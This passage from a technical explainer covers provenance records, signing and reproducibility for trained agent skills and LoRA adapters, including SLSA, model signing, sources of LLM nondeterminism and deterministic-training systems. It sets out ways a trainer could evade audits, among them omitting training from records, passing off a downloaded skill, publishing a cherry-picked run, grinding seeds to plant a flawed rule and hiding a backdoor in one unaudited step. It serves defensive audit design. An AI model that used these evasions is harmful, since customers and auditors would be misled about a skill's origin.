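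The adapter version poses a different problem because its policy changes at every update. Its base model has open weights, so a digest can pin them, but the firm would also need a digest of the adapter after each update to show which policy produced a given rollout. An adapter of 21.8 million numbers takes up about 44 megabytes at 16 bits per number, so the firm could store several hundred versions along with their digests.

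### How a valid record can leave out the cause

The table shows what a thorough firm would record, but SLSA requires much less. Its provenance format requires a `buildType`, the external parameters and the platform's identity. The list of dependencies is "best effort" even at Level 3. A record that omits both models could therefore pass every check the verifier has to make.

The simplest way to omit the training is to start the record after it, with the finished text as the source and its packaging as the build, as in a reproducible build. SLSA permits this once an employee has reviewed the text, because it defines a source as an artifact that people directly authored or reviewed, and does not trace provenance back any further. A Level 3 platform would then sign an accurate record of the packaging. This is also the easiest way to get a Level 3 record, so customers should expect to see it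 often. To rule it out, a customer has to require a `buildType` that stands for training rather than packaging.

A record can also cover a job that outputs a skill made elsewhere. SLSA Level 3 requires isolation from unintended influence, but it lets a job call outside services, including the developer's own machines. SkillOpt's method needs such calls to run on hosted models. However, the firm's job could also download a finished skill from the firm's own server and present it as the output. Only reading the training code would reveal this, and even a careful reader might miss it if the server imitated a model provider's interface.

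Publishing the luckiest of 20 runs is harder to deal with, because no part of the record would be false. In SLSA's description of forgery, a build with parameters P would produce file X, a build with parameters P′ would produce file Y, and the forger wants a record stating that P produced Y. This assumes that P always produces the same file. In skill training, P can produce X on one run and Y on another, so a firm that runs P 20 times gets 20 true records and can publish the one it likes.

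A public log could help, but only if the platform records every run when it starts. SLSA recommends publishing a digest of each attestation in a transparency log, a public list to which entries can only be added, but the firm would not publish the other 19. Verifiers can't count runs from the run identifier either, because by default they treat it as an opaque string.

Even if an honest firm trained once and listed everything, its record would show which edits the optimizer model proposed, but nothing in the record would make the model propose them again. The model could have proposed many different edits after reading the same rollouts.

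### What publishers sign today

Model signing today mostly concerns identity. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalog since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. It uses OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a format described in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025). The signer lists every file in a model with its digest and signs the list, so one signature can cover weights, settings and even datasets. The format reserves a place for further facts, and in June 2025 the OpenSSF working group planned to use it for details such as training data sources and the hardware used.

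Not everyone wants those facts under the same signature. The developer ralphbean notes in *OMS model signature and other attestations* that an OMS signature is already an in-toto statement, and that build provenance can be a separate statement about the same model. If the model's signature also covered a file that collects other attestations, each addition to that file would break the signature. Separate statements also seem better for skills, because new scans and tests will keep arriving after publication, and the platform that monitored the training is usually not the company that signs the package. But someone can delete a separate statement without breaking the signature. ralphbean proposes that customers refuse any model that lacks the attestations they require, which works if customers know what to require.

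*Signing ML Artifacts* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), sorts signed claims about models into three categories. The first is integrity claims, which tie a model to its digest. The wider aim is a verifiable record of a model's origin and every change to it. Here too, each consumer decides which policies to enforce.

NVIDIA has one of the most developed procedures for skills. Besides a scan, a skill card and an OMS signature, NVIDIA's *A Trust Pipeline for Agent Skills* describes two further checks. Software looks for duplicates in the catalog, and agents attempt a set of tasks with and without the skill, with the difference in their scores recorded in a benchmark file. NVIDIA wants to hold back skills that don't improve an agent's work, even if they do well on security. A customer gets good evidence of the skill's identity and some evidence of its behavior,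 but no evidence of where the instructions came from.

Users can also weaken the check by accident. NVIDIA recommends the strict check for production releases because it catches added files, but the sample command in its announcement of verified skills includes an option to ignore unsigned files. With that option on, the check would not flag a script that an attacker added to the folder.

Most skills come with far less. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the major community marketplaces require no security review before publication. It also describes a July 2026 campaign that reached more than 1.7 million installations and stole passwords and access keys from developers' machines before anyone disrupted it.

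### Proposals for agents and skill libraries

Several developers have tried to extend build records to agents. In *Proposal*, posted on SLSA's issue tracker, razashariff suggests four agent levels. Level 0 means an unknown source. Level 1 would require signed code and digests of the tool definitions, and Level 2 a signed build record. Level 3 would require SLSA Level 3 provenance for the agent's code, tools, model and configuration. Few agents that use a hosted model could reach Level 3, because the provider would have to publish provenance for the model's weights. The proposal covers the agent as its owner deploys it, not how the agent learned a skill. Version 1.2 of SLSA has tracks for builds and source code but none for agents.

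A draft `buildType` for code changes by AI agents comes closer to what a learned skill needs. It records the model, the tools, the restrictions on the agent, and the network and file activity that the platform observed. *docs(agent-commit/v0.2): document ResourceDescriptor byproduct pattern* (tomjwxf, 2026) describes how to include evidence from a second signer. The platform lists that evidence under `byproducts` by digest and address, and its own signature covers only the reference. In the example, a supervisor program signs a chain of 47 receipts for the agent's decisions with a key that the agent cannot reach. The draft's maintainer adopted the pattern in the next version. The pattern would suit skill training well. If model providers started signing each output, the build record could point to the signed outputs without the platform having to vouch for them.

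Registries can also hold such records. Hewett (2026), in *Model for Origin Attestation and Trust (MOAT)*, proposes a protocol for publishing agent content through registries that sign what they list. The SkillFortify tool from *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* writes a lockfile, a list of the exact skills a user has installed. The lockfile has fields for attestations, but signing is planned for a later version. SkillFortify's trust scale is modeled on SLSA, with formal verification as the fourth and highest level.

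The same paper's call for reproducible-build attestations in skill registries makes sense for packaging and for compiled scripts. If a registry also required them for training, it would reject almost every honestly trained skill but accept one from a firm that hid its training behind a packaging step. A registry would do better to accept a rebuild as evidence for the steps that repeat exactly, and a signed record with its archive of rollouts for the steps that do not.

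If a skill keeps changing after installation, its record must also cover those changes. Many agents maintain a library of skills and revise it as they work, so the library after one task affects how the agent behaves in the next. Li names ten operations on such libraries, among them adding, refining, merging, splitting and pruning. When an agent merges two skills, the provenance of the new one has to include the digests of both parents. The history should also include the digest of a pruned skill, because that skill may have guided the rollouts from which the agent learned a surviving one.

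One solution is to log every change. Each entry would hold the digests of the library before and after the change, the operation, the rollouts that prompted it and the result of any test. The library's previous state then serves as a dependency, and the owner can return to an earlier state if a revision turns out badly. Li treats provenance and rollback as part of managing a library, but found that current benchmarks under-report how libraries change over time. Without such a log, a customer who buys the spreadsheet skill and lets an agent improve it will soon have a file that matches no signed record.

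## Why does repeating the training give a different skill?

The customer who repeated the firm's training got a different skill even though the firm had been honest. Language models generate text partly at random, and the underlying arithmetic can vary slightly between runs. The models also change over time, as do the tools and websites that agents work with. Any one of these can change the file, and in most training runs several act at once.

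### Random draws

A language model computes a probability for every token it could write next, and a program then draws one. Suppose the optimizer model is drafting a rule for the spreadsheet skill and has written "Always write". It might give "values" a probability of 0.5, "computed" 0.3 and "static" 0.2. The program generates a pseudorandom number between 0 and 1. It picks "values" if the number is below 0.5, "computed" if it is between 0.5 and 0.8, and "static" if it is higher. A second run with a different number may pick a different word, and the model then writes the rest of the rule to follow from that word.

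A program that starts from the same seed draws the same random numbers each time. But the seed the firm gave the customer only controls how the tasks are split into sets, as in the experiments by Yang and colleagues. It doesn't affect the words a hosted model produces, because the provider's servers make the random draws that choose them.

Model providers offer little help with reproducing outputs. OpenAI calls its seed setting a "best effort" and says outputs will "mostly" be identical if the seed, the other settings and an identifier for the server configuration all match. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models on its own cloud, warns that variation is not uncommon even then. In *Create chat completion*, OpenAI recommends that new projects use its newer interface, Responses. Responses has no seed setting, and the older interface's is deprecated, according to *Is the seed parameter getting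 deprecated?*, a developer's post on OpenAI's forum.

Another approach is to avoid random draws. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the program favors more probable tokens, and at temperature 0 it always picks the most probable one. Not every hosted model allows this. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the setting, according to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers.

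Temperature 0 can also make an agent worse. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several coding agents ten times each on 500 software repair tasks. With one harness, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0. Another model, Devstral-2, did about equally well at 0.2 and 0. Scores varied from run to run at least as much at temperature 0 as at the higher settings, even though the program no longer drew anything at random.

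### The order of additions

Computers store the numbers in a language model with only a few significant digits, so they round after almost every addition, and the order of the additions can change the total. For example, suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1000 + 4, it rounds 1004 to 1000, then loses the second 4 in the same way and ends with 1000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and then 1000 + 8 = 1008, which it rounds to 1010.

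Three digits is realistic, since bfloat16, a common format for language models, keeps eight binary digits, or slightly less than three decimal ones. Even with far more digits, the total can still depend on the order of addition. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

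A computation is deterministic if it gives the same result each time on the same machine and setup. Most language models run on GPUs, chips with many cores that work at once. The operations a model uses to produce text usually add numbers in an order that doesn't depend on which core finishes first, so differences in finishing order don't usually explain why language models are not deterministic, although this is a popular explanation. When Thinking Machines multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical to the last bit.

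Thinking Machines found that the main cause is how servers group requests. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch (unrelated to SkillOpt's batches of training tasks), because handling one at a time would leave the GPU mostly idle. With a large batch, each core can compute a whole sum alone, but with a small batch, the program may split each sum among several cores to keep them busy and then add the partial results. That changes the order of the additions and therefore the last digits of the result. The same request may get different answers at noon and at three in the morning because fewer people are using the server at night.

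Under the Vienna summit's formula, the firm would have to list other people's traffic as an input. It can't, because only the provider sees that traffic.

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines gave the open-weight model Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. There were 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Thinking Machines then replaced the addition routines with ones that add in the same order for every batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. This shows that removing batch dependence was enough to remove the variation on that setup.

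Rounding can also change the output even when the seed is fixed. In the earlier example, a pseudorandom number of 0.5004 selects "computed". If rounding raises the probability of "values" from 0.500 to 0.501, the same number selects "values". *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) examines such shifts across several models and GPUs and reports that they are negligible for tokens with a probability close to 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. The risk is therefore greatest where several wordings are plausible, as is often the case when the model drafts a rule.

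Hardware adds more variation. A computation is bitwise reproducible if it gives the same bits on different machines as well as on the same one. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, ran models with a fixed seed under 12 combinations of batch size and number of GPUs. On a set of competition mathematics questions, the small model Qwen3-8B gave 12 different answers to every question. Routines like those that had solved the problem for Thinking Machines reduced the average only to about eight answers per question, because dividing a model among more GPUs also divides its sums differently. A customer who uses two GPUs to repeat a run that the firm did on eight should expect different text, even with the same weights and seed.

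### Models that change

A hosted model can change while keeping the same name, even partway through a training run. OpenAI warns that it may change the numerical configuration of its servers a few times a year, which would affect rounding even if the weights stayed the same.

Providers eventually withdraw old models, and then neither the customer nor the firm can repeat the run. Somebody could have archived the components that the old Android apps lacked, but the firm could not have archived the hosted weights because it never had a copy.

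With the adapter, the policy changes at every update. The customer and the firm can start from identical weights, but once their first updates differ, they collect experience from two different models.

### Tools, websites and clocks

An agent's next step depends on what its tools return, so researchers have to hold the tools fixed to study variation in the model alone. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) did this with ten simulated tools that always gave the same output for the same input. Real tools are less consistent. Bjarnason and colleagues name tool execution and timing, in addition to sampling, as possible causes of variation.

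Spreadsheet tasks are comparatively easy to control because the workbooks are files that don't change. But a formula that uses today's date gives a different result each day, and a newer version of the spreadsheet library may write a cell differently. A script that takes 29 seconds on the firm's machine finishes within a 30-second limit, but it might time out on a slower machine. The agent in the repeated training would then see an error message that the firm's agent never saw.

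Timing inside the training program can also change the skill. By default, SkillOpt uses 16 workers to examine groups of rollouts in parallel, then merges their proposals eight at a time. If an implementation collected the proposals in order of arrival, network delays would determine which ones the optimizer model considered together. Sorting the proposals before merging them would prevent this, just as sorting a list of files prevents a mismatch in an ordinary build.

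Training is harder to repeat for a skill such as booking flights or searching the news. Prices and articles change by the hour, and sites are redesigned without notice. An agent that returns to the same addresses a month later learns from different pages, and no setting on the customer's machine can restore the old ones.

### How one token becomes another file

Suppose each token in a second run has a 0.9999 probability of matching the first run if all earlier tokens have matched. The probability that a whole transcript of n tokens matches is then 0.9999ⁿ, which is about 90% for 1,000 tokens, about 37% for 10,000, and less than 0.01% for 100,000.

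SkillOpt's spreadsheet run used 21.4 million tokens, many of which the models read rather than wrote. If the models wrote only a tenth of them, an even chance of repeating the run would require fewer than one mismatch in about 3 million tokens. These figures are rough because some tokens are more likely to mismatch than others. But a match rate of 0.9999 per token is, if anything, too high for a hosted model. In the Feynman experiment, which was run at temperature 0, no answer appeared more than 78 times in 1,000, so two answers picked at random would match completely less than 8% of the time. That corresponds to an average match rate of at most 0.9975 per token.

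After the first mismatch, the two runs rarely converge again, because each model continues from the text it has already written. Bjarnason and colleagues compared 60,000 recorded attempts and found that runs on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and went on to different solutions. If one agent starts by opening the workbook and another by searching for a column header, they will get different tool results and may make different mistakes.

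These differences change which tasks an agent solves. In one harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% on all five, so about 37% were solved on some attempts but not others. Much of this variation doesn't appear in the overall score because gains on some tasks offset losses on others, but the score still varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points among ten runs with the same settings.

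SkillOpt's gate either accepts or rejects each edit, so such variation can change its decision. When an edited spreadsheet skill beats the unedited one by 28 selection tasks to 27, the two would tie if the edited skill failed one more task, and the program would reject the edit.

Suppose 30 of the 40 tasks always come out the same way and the other 10 each have a 50% chance of passing. An edit that changes the skill's wording but not its performance would still score strictly higher than the original about 41% of the time. If two runs tested this edit, one would accept it and the other would reject it almost half the time.

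A lucky score also has a lasting effect. The program saves each skill's selection score under a digest of its text and reuses that score instead of testing the same text again. If the current skill scored 28 by luck, every later edit has to reach 29, even if a fresh test of the current skill would give 26.

From then on, the two runs work on different files. The target model reads a different skill before every task and so produces different rollouts. The optimizer model receives a different list of rejected edits. Many of its edits also quote the exact text they replace or come after, so an edit written for one version may not apply to the other because the quoted text is missing.

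Training keeps few edits, so each decision to accept or reject one has a large effect on the finished skill. On a benchmark of questions about office documents, a single accepted update lengthened Yang and colleagues' skill from 145 tokens to 883. More than four-fifths of the finished file therefore depended on one comparison of two scores.

### Why adapters differ even when the words match

Many rounding errors do not change the generated text. If the probability of "values" moves from 0.500 to 0.501 and the program still draws "values", the file is identical. When training an adapter, the same small shift can change the weights, because the probabilities themselves are used to calculate the next update. Two runs can therefore produce the same words and still end with different weights.

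Reinforcement learning usually computes each token's probability twice. A fast inference engine, which runs the model to generate the rollouts, computes it first. The training engine then computes it again to work out how the weights should change. In practice the two results differ even with the same weights and text, because each engine divides the work among its GPUs in the way that best suits its task and so adds numbers in a different order.

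*Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (Zhu, Xin and colleagues, 2026) measured this mismatch while training Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with about 30 billion parameters, on mathematics problems for 300 steps. The ordinary engines disagreed on 88.2% of the tokens. The differences were small in absolute terms, but so are the changes that training makes. Among tokens the model was equally uncertain about, the typical mismatch was 65 to 96% as large as the typical change from one training update.

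The researchers also tested how far a tiny error spreads. They modified the engines to agree exactly, then ran the model twice on the same text, changing one number for one token by the smallest possible amount in one of the runs. On later tokens, the difference between the two runs was 69 to 91% as large as the usual mismatch between the ordinary engines. One reason is that this model sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, called experts, and a slight change can send a token to different ones. Checking that numbers match to, say, five decimal places therefore gives little protection against larger differences later in a repeated run.

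Part of the mismatch is a consistent bias. The engine that writes the text tends to pick tokens to which it gives a higher probability than the training engine does. This bias is slight on any one token but adds up over a long response, so the training engine learns from text that its own version of the model would be less likely to write.

In the run with ordinary engines, accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition fell from 34.3% to 2.2% by step 300. With engines that agreed exactly, accuracy under the same recipe kept improving and ended at 36.7%. Zhu and colleagues ran each version only once, so luck may have played a part. But a second run, which used a common correction for the mismatch, also collapsed, about 20 steps later than the first. In both failed runs, the mismatch began to rise 12 to 28 steps before the scores fell. Zhang and colleagues found a milder effect in a much smaller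 model, which solved 73% of a set of school mathematics problems when the engines agreed and 60% when they did not.

The mismatch doesn't always do harm. Lu, Ni and Li (2026), in *SCALERLT*, trained a model that passes each token through the same layers several times. With weights in bfloat16, 89 to 98% of its tokens fell outside a strict tolerance. But in a training run with responses of up to 512 tokens, only 0.02% of the tokens differed enough to trigger the training method's safeguard against large changes. Zhu and colleagues' two versions also scored almost the same for the first 120 steps, so a short training run may produce adapters that perform about equally well.

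That doesn't matter for a digest, which changes if any of the adapter's 21.8 million numbers differs. Avoiding this would require repeating the run in close detail. Lu and colleagues could reproduce the recorded probabilities to the last bit, but only with the same grouping of requests, order of steps and low-level routines. When they repeated the responses one at a time instead of in their original groups, the probabilities never matched exactly.

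The second half of each update adds another source of variation. The training engine passes backward through the model to work out how to change the weights, and a widely used routine for this step adds numbers in whatever order the cores finish. The popular explanation is therefore correct for part of training, although Thinking Machines rejected it for text generation.

### What the firm can fix

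How much of this the firm can control depends mainly on whether it runs the models itself.

| Cause | Open-weight model on the firm's machines | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws | Engineering can remove it, with fixed seeds | Outside the firm's control, but it can record the output |
| Order of additions | Engineering can remove it, usually at some cost in speed | Outside the firm's control, but it can record the output |
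| Policy changes during adapter training | Recording can capture each version | Outside the firm's control if the provider keeps the weights |
| Model updated or withdrawn | Engineering can remove it, by archiving the weights | Outside the firm's control |
| Tool versions, dates and time limits | Engineering can remove most of it | Engineering can remove most of it |
| Live websites | Recording can capture the pages the agent saw | Recording can capture the pages the agent saw |

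A recording helps only while the new run follows the same path as the original. If the customer's agent clicks a link that the firm's agent ignored, the archive won't contain the page. Similarly, a saved response from the optimizer model applies only to the prompt it answered, and a single different rollout would change that prompt.

Developers can replace a timestamp in a binary without changing how the program works, but a difference between two training runs can change what the skill does. In one run, the gate may accept the rule to write computed values into the cells, and in another it may reject that rule by a margin of one task, so the two skills could produce different workbooks from the same request. Removing that difference to make the digests match would mean rewriting the skill.

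## Can the training be made to replay exactly?

A training run can use random numbers and still give the same result every time. If the firm fixes every random draw and how every number is rounded, and its tools always return the same results, a customer who repeats the run gets the same skill, byte for byte.

Making the arithmetic repeatable on one machine is fairly easy, because most machine-learning software has a deterministic mode. That mode is enough only if the customer has the same hardware as the firm. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained models on three types of NVIDIA GPU with the same software version, seed and deterministic settings. Each type repeated its own results exactly, but the models differed between types. A customer with other hardware needs training that is bitwise reproducible across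 different hardware, which takes much more work.

### Making different machines agree

In September 2026 the company Gensyn released Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters. Outsiders can use ordinary hardware to replay any step of its pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge, fixed collection of text. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) describe in *OPEN-1B* how they removed each source of difference between machines.

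RepOps, Gensyn's library of mathematical operations, removes many of the differences between chips that prevent training from replaying exactly. It adds the numbers in each sum in the same order on every chip, even when a different order would be faster. To compute a × b + c, a chip can round once at the end or round after both the multiplication and the addition, so RepOps always rounds twice. Apple's GPUs turn numbers extremely close to zero into zero, while other chips keep them by default, so RepOps turns them into zero on every chip.

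Random numbers also have to be made reproducible, because the same seed gives different numbers on different chips. Even on one GPU, thousands of cores draw numbers at once, and which core gets which number depends on how the program divides the work. RepOps uses a counter-based generator, which computes each number directly from the seed and a position. The number at position 7,000 is the same whichever core computes it, and the cores don't have to coordinate their draws.

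The training text must also arrive in the same order. In ordinary training, the order changes with the number of GPUs. Open-1B's developers instead defined one sequence of text windows that depends only on the seed and the list of files, then divided it among the GPUs. With R GPUs, window m goes to GPU m mod R. Window 50 goes to GPU 2 when there are 48 GPUs and to GPU 18 when there are 32, but its text and its place in the sequence stay the same.

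The GPUs combine their results at each step in a fixed order, first within each machine and then between pairs of machines. A single computer can follow the same order by doing each GPU's work in turn.

### Sharing out the audit

Pretraining took 80,957 steps and about 28 days on 48 of NVIDIA's H100 GPUs. Repeating it on one H100 would take more than three and a half years, so Donaghy and colleagues propose that many people check individual steps. They released the dataset, the code, an audit program, a digest for every step, and a full checkpoint (the weights and the rest of the training state) for every 100th step. An auditor loads a checkpoint, replays a step and compares digests. A typical step took 28 seconds on the cluster, which is roughly 22 minutes of work for one H100, and a consumer GPU would take longer. To check a step between two checkpoints, an auditor would first have to replay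 the steps that lead up to it.

If auditors confirm every step, each starting from the state where the previous one ended, the final weights must have come from the declared data and code. A partial audit is much weaker. Donaghy and colleagues note that a trainer can plant a backdoor with only a few examples. A dishonest trainer could put all of them into one step and run the rest honestly, and a random check of 1% of the steps would miss the bad one 99% of the time. The auditors must also be independent, since a friend of the trainer could report a match without running anything.

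Training this way was about five times slower than with ordinary, well-optimized software on the full cluster of six machines, and 6.8 times slower on a single machine. Using 8-bit numbers for most of the multiplications limited the slowdown. With a more usual 16-bit format, the reproducible routines were about 12 times slower than ordinary ones on one machine. Computing the digests added another six seconds to each step. Partly because of these slowdowns, Open-1B was trained on only a tenth as much text as OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model, and its average benchmark score is lower, at 25.4 against 31.9.

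RepOps is proprietary, which weakens the audit. If the library contained a trap like the one in Thompson's compiler, every auditor who used it would reproduce the trap and report a match. Wheeler's remedy would work here, because fixed rules for rounding and ordering determine every result. If Gensyn published those rules in full, someone else could write a second library and compare its output with RepOps's.

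Open-1B's training is also easier to replay than a learned skill's, because pretraining reads files that already exist. In skill training, the model creates much of its own data by attempting tasks, so a replay has to reproduce the attempts as well as the updates.

### Finding the step where two runs part

If two parties have both done the training, a dispute between them can be settled without replaying everything. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts refereed delegation, which Canetti, Riva and Rothblum had developed for ordinary programs. A client gives the same job to two or more providers. If their results differ, a referee with little computing power, who can be the client, works out who is wrong.

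Suppose the firm and an outside auditor both train the adapter for 1,024 steps, starting from the same weights, and end with different digests. Somewhere there must be a step that both began in the same state and ended in different ones. The referee can find it by halving the range:

1. The referee asks both sides for their digest after step 512. The digests match, so the runs parted later.
2. The digests after step 768 differ, so the runs parted between steps 512 and 768.
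3. The digests after step 640 match, and those after step 704 differ.
4. Six more comparisons narrow the range to a single step. The digests match after step 700 and differ after step 701.

Ten comparisons are enough because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Verde uses fewer rounds by sending more digests in each. If each side sent the digests after steps 32, 64, 96 and so on, the referee would see the first mismatch at step 704. Both sides would then rerun steps 673 to 704, about 3% of the training, and send a digest for each step. This second round would reveal the mismatch at step 701.

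The referee could recompute step 701, but for a large model even one step may require too much computation. Verde repeats the search inside the step, which consists of a long series of operations such as matrix multiplications. Each side sends digests of every operation's inputs and outputs, and the referee looks for the first operation on which they disagree. If one side used the wrong operation or the wrong input, the referee can tell from the model's description and the earlier digests. If only the outputs differ, the referee recomputes that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

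This guarantees the right result as long as at least one provider is honest. If both cheat in the same way, their digests match and no dispute begins. A customer would therefore have to choose an auditor with no ties to the firm, and would pay for at least two full training runs. The reproducible routines add to the cost because they are slower. In tests by Arun and colleagues, training a LoRA adapter for a model of 8 billion parameters took 126% longer with RepOps than with standard routines. This slowdown is smaller than Open-1B's, partly because the standard routines in the comparison used slower 32-bit arithmetic on a single GPU.

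Srivastava and colleagues had used the same kind of search a year earlier, but their trainer removed most of the differences between GPUs by computing each result with extra digits and then rounding it. Rounding fails when a result lies close to a boundary. If one GPU gets 2.4999 and another 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. In such cases the trainer recorded which way it had rounded, and the auditor rounded the same way.

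This method produced identical weights on all three GPU types for an image model and for GPT-2, a small language model. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long. For GPT-2, the rounding log took up about 20 megabytes per step, though the auditor needed only around 20 of the recorded decisions. Arun and colleagues object that nothing guarantees all the differences will stay within the extra digits. RepOps fixes the order of the additions, so it needs neither that assumption nor the log.

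### Replaying reinforcement learning

To replay the adapter's training, a customer has to reproduce the rollouts, the probabilities computed from them, and the weight updates. Two systems from November 2026 reproduce the rollouts and probabilities with modest overhead.

*DETENT* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) deals with the effect of other people's requests on a model's output. An inference engine has several routines for each operation and picks one based on the size of the batch of requests. Existing deterministic modes allow only one cautious routine per operation, which makes the engine slow. Xin, Feng and colleagues observed that many of the fast routines give the same bits for any batch, as long as the engine doesn't switch between them. Their software analyzes how the engine chooses a routine, finds the few values through which the batch affects that choice, and fixes them before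 the engine starts. For one model of 30 billion parameters, it had to fix nine values.

The researchers then generated 512 rollouts with fixed seeds on each of three models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. When they repeated the rollouts alongside different requests, all 512 matched bit for bit on every model. Throughput was 8 to 16% lower than with the ordinary engine. They also built a training engine on the same routines. Over a run of 100 steps, it matched the inference engine on every token, and each step took at most 4% longer per token than usual. In a second experiment with a smaller model, the overhead was 18%.

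These results hold only for one model, hardware set-up and choice of fixed values, so a customer who divides the model among a different number of GPUs can get different text. The experiments also only replay rollouts from given weights, and do not repeat a whole training run and compare the final weights. Xin and colleagues name reinforcement learning for agents, the kind a spreadsheet skill needs, as their next target.

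Zhu and colleagues made their two engines agree using a system called Unimatch, which lets each engine divide the model among its GPUs differently. It does this by removing the additions whose order matters. Where possible, one GPU computes a whole sum, so there are no partial results to combine. Elsewhere, Unimatch converts the numbers to integers before adding them. Integer addition needs no rounding, so 1000 + 4 + 4 is 1008 in any order.

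The two engines agreed on all 16.6 billion tokens of the training run. A step took 0.98 to 1.04 times as long as with the ordinary engines, but the training engine's peak memory use rose by 21 to 34% in a long step. Older systems that make both engines add numbers in the same order can reduce training throughput by up to 91%.

But Unimatch makes two engines agree within one run, and this doesn't ensure that a second run ends with the same adapter. Its guarantee covers the probabilities but not the weight update computed from them. In the attention layers, that update still depends on how the training engine divides long texts among GPUs. A customer who divides them differently could start from the same weights and rollouts, compute the same probabilities, and still have a different adapter after the first update.

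Open-1B's developers made updates repeatable, but only for pretraining and with much higher overhead. Some evidence suggests that a whole reinforcement learning run can be repeated too. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) reports that the developers of SGLang, a widely used inference engine, achieved fully reproducible reinforcement learning together with a project called slime. A firm offering this for its adapter would still have to hold the spreadsheet tools, dates and time limits fixed.

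A text skill should be easier to replay than an adapter if both the target model and the optimizer model have open weights. Its training consists only of text generation, tool calls and ordinary program code. An engine like Detent could repeat the generation. The firm could borrow the idea of a counter and compute a seed for each request from the main seed, the training step and the task number, so that the order in which requests finish would not affect the seeds. It would also have to sort the proposed edits before merging them. The run is small enough for one customer to repeat in full, which avoids the weakness of a partial audit.

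### Should replay be a requirement?

Hatta argues that advanced AI systems should be required to be reproducible. The argument starts from copyleft, the rule in some software licenses that anyone who distributes a modified program must also share its source code. Copyleft depends on the source producing the program, and Hatta points out that nobody can check this for a model whose training does not repeat. AI also makes copyleft easier to escape. In March 2026 the maintainer of chardet, a Python library, released a new version under a looser license after an AI agent had rewritten the code in about five working days. Hatta argues that when code is this easy to rewrite, a verifiable account of how a system was made is what remains scarce and worth regulating.

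That argument applies well to text skills. A rival could have a model reword a 900-token skill in seconds. Producing a replayable training run that ends in the reworded text would be much harder, unless the rival listed the copied skill as the starting text, where anyone could see it.

Hatta sets out seven requirements. They are meant for systems that can improve or copy themselves, but most also apply to the spreadsheet skill.

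| Requirement | What it asks for | Can the firm meet it with open-weight models? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Complete inputs | The exact data, code, settings, starting weights or seed, software and hardware | Yes, if it discloses its tasks |
| 2. Deterministic training | Identical bits or, where that is infeasible, a stated tolerance and a statistical test | Probably for the text skill, with more difficulty for the adapter |
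| 3. Toolchain and hardware | Named hardware, or routines that make different hardware agree | Yes, most easily by naming the hardware |
| 4. Third-party attestation | Outside bodies that repeat the training, or at least run the model, and publish digests | Only if an outside body takes on the work |
| 5. Log of self-modification | A signed record of every change a system makes to itself | Yes, if an agent keeps revising the skill and logs each change |
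| 6. Recursive verifiability | Training that stays reproducible after the system has changed its own training code | Not applicable unless the agent rewrites the training program |
| 7. Affordability | Small models first, and checks on samples of larger runs | Yes, because the run is small |

Hatta presents the sixth requirement as a research target that no existing design has been shown to meet. The second and seventh requirements are more concerning because they weaken the rule for the largest systems. Hatta concedes that full replay of a trillion-parameter model is unrealistic to demand at 2026 prices, and would accept a numerical tolerance and spot checks instead. Spot checks can easily miss a single dishonest step, and a tolerance gives up the exact equality that makes a reproducible build convincing. The strict version of the rule would therefore apply mainly to small models and skills,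 which are cheap to replay.

Under the first requirement, the firm must disclose its seed but does not have to explain how it chose that seed. This gap affects even the smallest skill.

### The seed that the trainer picked

Suppose each training run has a 1% chance of producing a spreadsheet skill with a flaw, such as a rule that makes the agent skip hidden rows when it adds up a column. If the firm trains with 100 different seeds, the probability that at least one skill has the flaw is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and with 300 seeds it is about 95%. A firm that wanted the flaw could keep training until it appeared and publish only that run. The customer could replay the run and get a perfect match, because the tasks, code and seed would be the ones the firm had declared.

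The same trick lets an ambitious firm publish the luckiest of 20 runs, which is probably the more common temptation. Cost limits how many runs a firm can try. If each run used as many tokens as SkillOpt's spreadsheet training, 100 runs would take about 2 billion tokens. A firm may be able to afford that, but it couldn't afford enough runs to find a flaw that appears once in a million.

An ordinary-looking seed is weak evidence that the trainer didn't search for a favourable run. Open-1B's seed is 42, which programmers often pick as a joke, so it raises no suspicion. But the data order also depends on digests of the text sources' names, so a trainer could keep the seed and change the order by renaming a source. Srivastava and colleagues describe a similar freedom in their own method. A trainer who knows the auditor's GPU and finds n results close to a rounding boundary can choose among 2ⁿ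 models, although Srivastava and colleagues expect those models to differ very little. In Detent, the firm could vary the fixed values instead of the seed. The software found about 1.6 million permissible combinations for one model, though not all of them change the output.

One remedy is to make the firm commit to everything else before anyone knows the seed. It could work like this:

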